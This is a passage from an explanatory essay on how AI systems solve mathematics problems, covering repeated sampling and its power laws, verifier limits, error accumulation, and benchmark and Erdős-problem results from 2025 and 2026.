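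The two explanations become harder to distinguish when solutions are long. Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL's gains may come from skills that the starting model had but could not reliably combine. One of the three tasks is to color a graph with 20 points. If a model chose each color correctly half the time, and the choices were independent, it would color the whole graph correctly about once in a million attempts. If training raised its accuracy to 99% per point, it would succeed 82% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but in practice it could complete the whole task only afterward.

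Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and from training runs that academic groups or small teams could afford. The leading laboratories rarely release their models as they were before reinforcement learning. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how often the model that found the unit distance counterexample would have found it without that training.

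## How far can more attempts make up for weaker reasoning?

Reinforcement learning raises the chance that one attempt succeeds. Someone who can't retrain a model can still run it many times, and a single success is enough if a verifier recognizes it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this goes by giving models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. The title refers to the idea that monkeys hitting keys at random forever would eventually type any given text.

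The team measured pass@k over each set of problems, which it called coverage:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Competition programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

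On SWE-bench Lite, a weaker model given repeated attempts solved more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

The Pythia result is the most striking but the least reliable. The researchers graded only final answers, so a model with 160 million parameters may have guessed many of them. They read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from a much larger model working on school-level problems. On CodeContests, where a lucky guess is much less likely, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect Pythia's training data contained too little code.

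### Why the gains slow down

If a model had a 10% chance on every problem in a set, 100 attempts would leave only about 0.003% of them unsolved. Real progress is much slower. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often follows a rule of the form

−log c ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Once the model has solved most of the problems, the left side is almost equal to the share still unsolved. This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor, 10^b. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve it.

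Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where this rule comes from. On any one problem, the chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, and data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems confirmed this. But p varies between problems. The model solves the easy ones early, so problems on which its chances are tiny make up a growing share of those left.

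For example, if p is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

Ten attempts leave 9% of the problems unsolved, 100 leave 1% and 1,000 leave 0.1%. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that coverage follows a power law with exponent b for large k if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A small b means many problems have a very small p.

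A power law describes a whole set of problems, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular problem will ever be solved. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, then 10,000 attempts will solve the problem with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If the chance is one in a billion, the same 10,000 attempts will solve it about 0.001% of the time, and reaching 63% would take a billion attempts. The two problems are hard to tell apart even after 1,000 attempts, because the first is still unsolved about 90% of the time.

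### Shared blind spots and missing verifiers

A model's average success rate can make repeated attempts look more promising than they are. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set, 20 attempts at each would solve about 88% of them. But a model could also average 10% on the first attempt by having a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, because those need a construction that it never produces. In that case, 20 attempts would solve only about 49%, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

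Adding a second model helps if its blind spots are different. If both models learned from similar data, they may miss the same construction.

A right answer also has to be found among the wrong ones. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick one answer per problem without looking at the reference solutions, using majority voting, a reward model (a network trained to rate answers) and a combination of the two. Over the same increase in attempts, the biggest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't pick a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts if some wrong answer appears more often.

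A checker that is usually right may not be good enough either. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones, and the model's chance of success is one in 10,000. In 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about one correct solution and 100 wrong ones. More attempts don't change that ratio, so the harder the problem is for the model, the more accurate the checker has to be.

Lean's proof checker meets this standard, provided the formal statement is right. Software tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results for the same program.

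When the checker is another language model, it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it checks. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an invalid proof by Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini. The proof contained a well-hidden error about multiplicity, and GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating exactly what was wrong because that required a counterexample that was outside the model's knowledge and rarely turned up in web searches.

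### One long attempt

When attempts are independent, the model can't use what it found in earlier ones. An agent that keeps notes can build on partial results, so it may need far fewer tries. Suppose a proof needs six lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one), and the model finds a proof of each in one try out of ten. An independent attempt has to get all six right, which happens about once in a million attempts. An agent that can check each lemma and keep the ones it has proved needs about 60 tries at individual lemmas.

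The saving depends on the checks, because without them the agent may build for hours on a false lemma. The example also assumes that the agent knows which six lemmas to prove, which may be the hardest part of the problem. If it has chosen the wrong ones, it may stay on the wrong route because it relies on its notes, while a separate attempt would start afresh.

Many harnesses therefore combine the two approaches. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations involved about ten thousand agents. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia generates, verifies and corrects a solution in a loop, and searches the web to check the theorems it uses.

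*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) shows how long such a loop can continue when the checking is strict. Its system, Aria, worked on the core of Iris, a framework for proving that programs behave correctly. One agent wrote a proof of each lemma, and Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked it. If Coq rejected the proof, another agent used the error message and the part still unproved to revise it until Coq accepted it or the agent reached a limit. Aria proved 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours without human help. Iris's own proofs are public, so the model may have seen many of them in training. The run is therefore better evidence that Aria can keep working for a long time than that it can find original proofs.

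Elaborate note-keeping may matter less than checking. The agent in *FrontierMath Erdős* has a lasting memory and a to-do list, and can delegate work to other agents. On OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, an agent with these features was no more accurate than one with minimal tools. Both agents could try something, read the result and try again, so the comparison didn't measure the value of revising.

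### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks from 2023 that long outputs are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

This is the bound by Dziri and colleagues, described earlier, when errors can't be repaired. With e at 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer is correct about 0.005% of the time. If this bound described language models accurately, letting them reason for longer would make them worse.

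The weakest assumption is that errors are permanent, because models trained with reinforcement learning often return to an earlier step, notice a mistake and try a different approach.

External checks have a similar effect. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a checker catches 99% of the wrong steps and the model redoes them. A chain of 1,000 steps is then correct about 90% of the time, but one of 100,000 steps is correct only about 0.005% of the time. Imperfect checking therefore allows much longer chains without removing the limit. Removing it requires a checker that misses no errors, as Coq and Lean are meant to be.

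Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, show how much longer the chains have become. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

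LeCun's formula can be adapted to these figures by assuming that failures occur at a constant rate per hour of human work. A model with horizon h would then complete a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). With a horizon of 16 hours, it would complete five-hour tasks about 80% of the time and 32-hour tasks 25% of the time. By the same formula, the failure rate fell at least 270-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. So even if errors accumulate as LeCun described, his argument does not determine how rare they can become.

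The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software and related fields, where a program can score the result, so the figure may not carry over to work that is harder to check. A longer horizon could also reflect either stronger reasoning or more sustained attention, since a model could complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes or by spending more effort finding them.

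### First Proof

First Proof, a project by 11 mathematicians, makes it easier to compare the two. Its problems come from mathematicians' own unpublished research, so they are solvable, but their proofs should not be on the web. In February 2026, the group published ten lemmas and gave everyone a week to prove them.

According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved two of the ten problems in the team's own tests. Amateurs and professional mathematicians then built harnesses in which several models checked one another's work for mistakes, but these solved only one more. Private models did much better. An internal OpenAI model produced five proofs that appeared to be correct, and Aletheia produced six, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Each system solved several problems that the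 other did not, and together they solved as many as eight, at least partially. The Harvard Mathematics Department gives a more cautious total of at least six.

Some of the problems were less new than the organizers intended. Public models solved two of them, and Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a proof nearly identical to one of those solutions already existed. A sketch of another proof was also available online, but the models the team tested couldn't fill in the gaps.

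OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) suggests that reasoning strength explains much of the difference. OpenAI used a model that was still in training, which at first solved the same two problems as the public models and then solved at least three more as training continued. But OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to clarify proofs after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. The improvement therefore came from an unknown mixture of a stronger model, more attempts and human help.

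Finding the correct answers was a problem in practice too. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage."

For the next round, the organizers ran every system themselves on ten new problems, without human help, and asked 30 experts to referee the solutions anonymously. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report the results from June. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem, along with three academic harnesses. One of these, ProofCouncil, relied mainly on the same OpenAI model but could also consult Claude and Gemini. First Proof (2026) repeated the test in October with ten more problems, GPT-6 Astra and a new version of ProofCouncil:

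| Round | OpenAI model, one prompt | Cost | ProofCouncil | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 4 or 5 of 10 | $117 | 6 or 7 of 10 | $3,186 |
| October | 7 of 10 | $36 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

The uncertain scores for June, from Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reflect solutions whose flaws were on the border between minor and major. In each round, the harness solved about two more problems than the model did with one prompt, but it cost 27 times as much in June and 52 times as much in October. Astra with one prompt did about as well in October as ProofCouncil had in June, at roughly 1% of the cost. The problems were different, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a few months of progress in the underlying model improved results about as much as a large increase in effort.

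Neither round tested simple repetition, so we can't tell whether ProofCouncil's design did better than repetition would have. For the price of ProofCouncil's run in June, the organizers could have given ChatGPT 5.5 Pro every problem about 27 times. That would have produced about 270 proofs, and someone would have had to find the good ones.

Even a single prompt can set off a lot of work that the user doesn't see. Scientific American describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as a framework of several models, some of which check the work and direct the others to keep trying. In preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit, ordinary GPT-5.5 solved none of the ten problems.

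On some problems, extra effort did not help at all. In the June round, ProofCouncil spent $951 on a problem in metric geometry, a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, spent $208 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent $10, but none of them made substantial progress. All three used the same model, so they may have shared a blind spot. A fourth system, built on Gemini, also failed, but technical faults had disrupted its run. The systems' successes were also similar, as three of them solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting an earlier proof by the mathematician who had contributed the problem.

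The referees often found that a proof worked out the routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments." Errors in these proofs were spread unevenly over the text, whereas the constant error rate in LeCun's argument would imply an even spread. Generating more text of the same kind would not help if every version skipped the same difficult step.

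There was evidence of both stamina and originality. Scientific American reported that on one problem, an AI system carried out to the end a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious. On another problem, in probability theory, a system found a new approach that impressed the referees.

The sharpest contrast, from October, is between Humanize and Astra in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, spent about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Astra solved seven problems for $36. Money is only a rough measure of effort, especially since Humanize used a self-hosted copy of its model, but spending about 55 times as much clearly didn't make up for weaker reasoning.

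At $3.60 per problem, 10,000 attempts with Astra would cost $36,000, which a company might well pay for an important result. A billion attempts would cost $3.6 billion.

### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof's problems had solutions that people could write up in a few pages. Epoch AI, a research institute, went further in September 2026 with 68 Erdős conjectures that nobody had settled. Thomas Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a correct proof is easy to recognize. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

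According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. That difference alone is weak evidence, since a model with a 3% chance on each conjecture would score zero about 13% of the time. But Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a modified agent, and solved five conjectures in all:

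| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On conjectures 74 and 126, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models failed on both with that budget. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so Sol could generate roughly twice as many on the same budget. Astra's advantage on these two conjectures must therefore be mainly stronger reasoning.

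The other three needed more effort. Conjecture 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem," concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1). Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra constructed sets that make this fraction as small as one likes.

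Astra first disproved conjecture 1 during the official run, but the success didn't count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated costs using Sol's. As a result, Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 before they reached the limit. Epoch later recalculated the costs and excluded the disproof, which had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra had paced its work by a budget that looked larger than it was.

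Finding all five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Spending about eleven times as much brought three more solutions, one of which Astra had already found in the official run. Epoch warns that the extra attempts were not systematic, so this ratio is not a general rule.

Astra's chance of success varied widely between conjectures. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five and in none of 172 on 56 others, each of which it tried two to five times. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen conjectures. But two to five failures don't prove that Astra can't solve a conjecture. If it had a 30% chance on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

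Some failures may also be due to the effort required to write proofs in Lean. The OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. An agent with a $300 budget might find a proof but be unable to finish formalizing it.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that a single internal model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt, and averaged three hours of computation per solution. If so, a stronger model quickly solved some conjectures on which Astra had failed repeatedly. But three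 hours of computation could mean one copy of the model or many running at once, so the figure doesn't show how much effort each solution took.

A weaker model's failures don't always mean that it lacks the strength, either. One of the results OpenAI announced for Astra in August was a proof that nonsofic groups exist. These are infinite algebraic structures that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. According to a comment thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Sol and Claude Fable later proved this too, in ordinary chats without a harness. But they had the advantage that someone already knew a model could answer the question.

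## How many open problems had simply lacked attention?

A problem can stay open because experts tried it and failed, or because hardly anyone tried. If hardly anyone had worked on the problems that AI has solved, the solutions are mainly evidence of sustained attention, and a patient expert might have found them too.

Mathematicians have good reasons to leave even an easy problem alone. Suppose a list contains 100 obscure problems, and the right specialist could solve five of them in a week each, but nobody knows which five. Spending a week on every problem would take one person about two years and produce five minor results. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that most Erdős problems have no wider implications. The article adds that a solution to an obscure one is rarely worth submitting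 to a journal and that later papers rarely cite it. Two years on such a list would be a serious risk for someone whose next job depends on publications.

Nobody is the right specialist for all 100 problems. Someone may also have already solved a given problem, which can be hard to discover because Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and his questions are scattered among many poorly organized sources. As Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), mathematicians have wasted a good deal of effort on problems whose solutions were already known.

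Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has worked on many of these problems. He describes a core of very interesting and extremely difficult problems, and a long tail that few people have explored. Many problems in the tail are easy enough for current AI tools. But it is hard to tell which group a problem belongs to unless an expert searches the literature, and experts have little reason to do that for a minor question.

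Thomas Bloom launched erdosproblems.com in 2023, partly in the hope that modern techniques would solve the obscure problems and leave only the hard ones. Progress was slow at first. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, about five or six a month, and some of those had been solved years before.

### The ten "solutions" of October 2025

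In October 2025, Sawhney, then at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's site and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then looked for others. In all, they found published solutions to ten problems that the site didn't list as solved, and partial progress on ten more.

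Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

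GPT-5 had achieved what this report calls recall, with the help of a search tool. That was still useful, because some of these solutions are very hard to find. Scientific American reports that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settled problem 1089 without the paper's author realizing it. Searching for Erdős's name won't find a paper that doesn't mention him, so someone has to read the paper with the problem in mind. A model can do that for hundreds of problems.

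### Problem 728

That December, two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to AI models. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problems were easier than they were. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

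By 4 January 2026 they had a better case in problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, and Barreto checked the proof with Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic. Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously," after some feedback on a first attempt, and that he knew of no earlier published solution.

He also explained that there was little earlier work because Erdős had misstated the problem. Users of Bloom's site had worked out the version he must have intended only a few months earlier, so few people had had a chance to try it. Soon afterward, mathematicians noticed that the model's method closely resembled one in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who then showed that his own methods solve the problem too. An expert who knew that paper could probably have solved problem 728 quickly, but only after coming across the question.

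Other problems were easy because they were misstated. Erdős left out a condition in two of the three papers where he posed problem 124, and without it the answer follows from a known theorem. Nobody noticed until the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem and the system solved the weaker version within hours.

In January, Tao said that on harder problems, long exchanges between people and AI had produced moderately complicated new solutions. For the most difficult papers, he said, people had done most of the work themselves and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, numerical calculations and references.

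### Problem 1196

Three months later, Price got a result that didn't fit this pattern. A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of them divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each number a in the set contributes 1/(a log a) to a sum, where log is the natural logarithm. Problem 1196 is to determine whether this sum must stay below a bound that approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set grows.

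Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum thread started by the user pr337h4m, includes the prompt, in which Price told the model not to search the internet and presented the problem as a test of creative proof-writing. The model worked on the problem for 80 minutes.

According to Physics World, mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years and had always started from Erdős's probabilistic restatement of it. The model took a different route and reached a correct proof in less than a page. Nature (2026) reports that the strategy surprised specialists. The model's own text was hard to follow, though. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who studies primitive sets, told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, 2026) that an expert had to sift through it to understand what it meant.

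Price, Barreto, Tao, Lichtman and others published a cleaner version in May. It uses the classical fact that the logarithms of a number's prime factors add up to the logarithm of the number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. They use this to define a random walk that starts at a very large number and repeatedly divides by a prime or a power of a prime. From 12, the walk goes to 6 or to 3 with probability log 2/log 12 each, about 28%, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, about 44%.

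Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. If the starting number is chosen suitably, the probability that the walk visits a large number a is close to 1/(a log a). The probabilities of events that exclude one another can't add up to more than 1, which gives the limit in the problem. (The walk also uses probability, but in a different way from Erdős's restatement.)

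The proof is reliable because the harness described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) has since formalized it in Lean, along with proofs of two related problems, 164 and 1217, from the same paper. Lichtman had suspected since graduate school that these problems belonged together, and said the new method confirmed it. Tao was more reserved, calling the result "a nice achievement" but saying it was too early to judge its long-term significance.

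Lack of attention explains this success less well than the one on problem 728, since specialists had tried problem 1196 and 80 minutes is a short time for a research problem. Perhaps the model succeeded partly because it didn't start where the specialists had. But Price and Barreto had tried many problems, and without a count of their failures we can't estimate how likely such a success was.

### A sweep of 700 problems

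Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test that also includes the failures. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, they gave a Google DeepMind system 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system checked its own proofs and passed on those it rated promising. Human experts then judged whether each proof was correct, whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and whether it was new.

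| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions from the system | 212 | 30.3% |
| Candidates that the experts could grade | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

The system therefore produced one apparently new solution for every 140 problems. It checked its own work poorly, since 137 of the 200 candidates the experts could grade were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but missed the point of the question, often because the wording allowed a trivial answer. The system saved the experts from searching for proofs, but they had to grade 40 candidates for each apparently new solution.

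Feng and colleagues originally counted six new solutions, then found that their solution to problem 935 was a rediscovery. Quanta Magazine later put the number at four. The team also warns of "subconscious plagiarism," in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it.

In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational if the whole numbers aₙ grow fast enough. The system proved that it must, which solved problem 1051 in the catalog. Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty." They believe that the right expert could have solved them, but that experts' time is limited. They are probably right about these problems, but obscurity can't explain every open problem in the catalog, because the system failed on almost all of them.

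### AlphaProof Nexus

Lean can do most of the checking. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proofs in Lean, revise them when Lean reports an error, and build on one another's best drafts. They can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, a program trained with reinforcement learning to prove theorems.

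The team ran it on all 353 Erdős problems already translated into Lean. It solved nine (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each. The nine include two parts each of problems 12 and 741, and two of the nine are variants of the problems as listed. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, about 9%.

The cost per problem leaves out the 344 failures. If each had also cost $300, the search would have cost about $106,000, or almost $12,000 per solution. The actual cost may well be higher, because the system could continue for up to 3,000 rounds on a problem it couldn't solve. The search would still be cheap compared with paying specialists to spend a week on each of the 353 problems.

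At least one of the nine problems had already received attention. Problem 12, from 1970, concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. Erdős and András Sárközy asked how dense such a set can be, and several papers had dealt with the question before Nexus answered it by constructing a set.

The team then retried the nine solved problems with a much simpler agent, in which copies of the model worked separately and got feedback only from Lean. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the agent solved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. When the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models, the agent solved none.

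The smaller models worked on the same problems with the same kind of feedback, so a lack of attention can't fully explain their failure. A problem may have been neglected and still require a certain level of reasoning. If so, neglect explains why experts had not solved it, and improvements in the models explain why AI began to solve such problems only recently.

Many of Nexus's best drafts also moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma that restated the original question in slightly different words. Others cited theorems that didn't exist. These failures didn't look like near misses, so running the system for longer might only have produced more drafts of the same kind.

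### Ten advances and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI works on a larger scale but reveals less about its methods. On 1 August 2026, it announced ten mathematical advances by GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. They included the proof that nonsofic groups exist, described earlier, and solutions to three Erdős problems. Epoch AI noted the following month that AI companies had disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. The number of problems attempted matters because ten successes would be a success rate of 50% if the model tried 20 problems, but only 0.5% if it tried 2,000.

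On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it gave a rough number of attempts, the 4,000 mentioned earlier. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it considered significant. The three large searches had very different yields:

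| Search | Problems tried | Apparently new results | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini sweep | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's internal model | about 4,000 | 372 families | about 9% |

Only the first two searches used problems from Bloom's catalog, and experts had not checked most of OpenAI's results before publication, so the increase only partly measures progress.

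Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results came with a proof in Lean, which would be about 156 results if each family has one main result. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections to research, that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

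On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says its own audit found the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts. These 17 manuscripts are only 2.4% of the total, but few people could have read many of the others in a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

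Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. But Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians' work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era.

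Several of the claimed results concern well-known problems. They include a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, an answer to the free group factor problem (which dates from the 1940s), and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. Experts have spent whole careers on questions like these, so if the proofs hold up, lack of attention can't explain why the questions were still open.

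At the other extreme, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had come up with these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. A question that nobody has asked has had no human attention, so answering it doesn't show that the model can do what experts could not. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

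OpenAI reports that the average result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If all 4,000 problems had taken that long, the total would be 12,000 hours. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need six years to spend as much time on them, not counting the time needed to learn the fields involved.

### Breadth or depth?

Some mathematicians have argued that solving neglected problems like these shows little about how deeply a model can reason. In February 2026, Daniel Litt told Scientific American that some people online had "vastly overhyped" every individual result. Carlo Pagano, who had worked on the Gemini sweep, wanted to see AI tested on problems of broader interest. They were right on the evidence available then, because most of the AI contributions had been literature searches, and the new proofs mainly applied existing methods to questions that few people had studied.

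A later tally in *From Solvers to Research* supports part of their case. Among contributions made without significant human involvement, it lists about 60 for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For another 25 or so, someone found comparable work afterward, and nearly 40 built on work that was already known. So about 30% of the roughly 85 contributions that might have looked new at first turned out to have a precedent.

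Problems on Bloom's site are also being solved faster, though AI is not the only reason. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, which leaves 420 solved. By August 2026, it listed 652 as open and 565 as solved. That is 145 more solved problems in about nine months, or 16 a month, roughly three times the earlier rate. But Bloom had added a comment section in August 2025, and people who met there began helping one another solve problems. He also kept adding problems, some of which may already have been solved when he added them.

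Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. Their success fits the view that the problems had mainly lacked attention. Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he can't have supplied the difficult steps. He chose problems, wrote prompts and asked new copies of the model to check earlier answers until an answer held up.

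The argument about leftovers has weakened since February, however. Specialists had worked for decades on problem 1196 and on problem 90, the unit distance conjecture. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved a quarter of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, although Bloom had chosen the conjectures partly for their difficulty. Epoch AI reports that the training data of every model it tested ended before any of these solutions appeared. If AI could only solve neglected problems, we would expect it to have made much less progress on this list.

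Working on many problems could also lead a model to important proofs in which no single step is very difficult. A specialist who has tried one approach for years may not know that a method from another field applies, and a model that tries thousands of problems gets many chances to find such a match. Each match might take little reasoning once someone has thought of it, as with Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

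### Using up the problems

Finding proofs used to be the slowest step. After GPT-5.5 appeared and the solution to problem 1196 became widely known, the number of claimed solutions to Erdős problems awaiting assessment rose from one or two at a time to nearly 20. Tao described this as a transition from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" and said that mathematicians couldn't verify and absorb proofs as fast as AI could generate them. Expert attention is still scarce, but people now need it more for reading proofs than for finding them.

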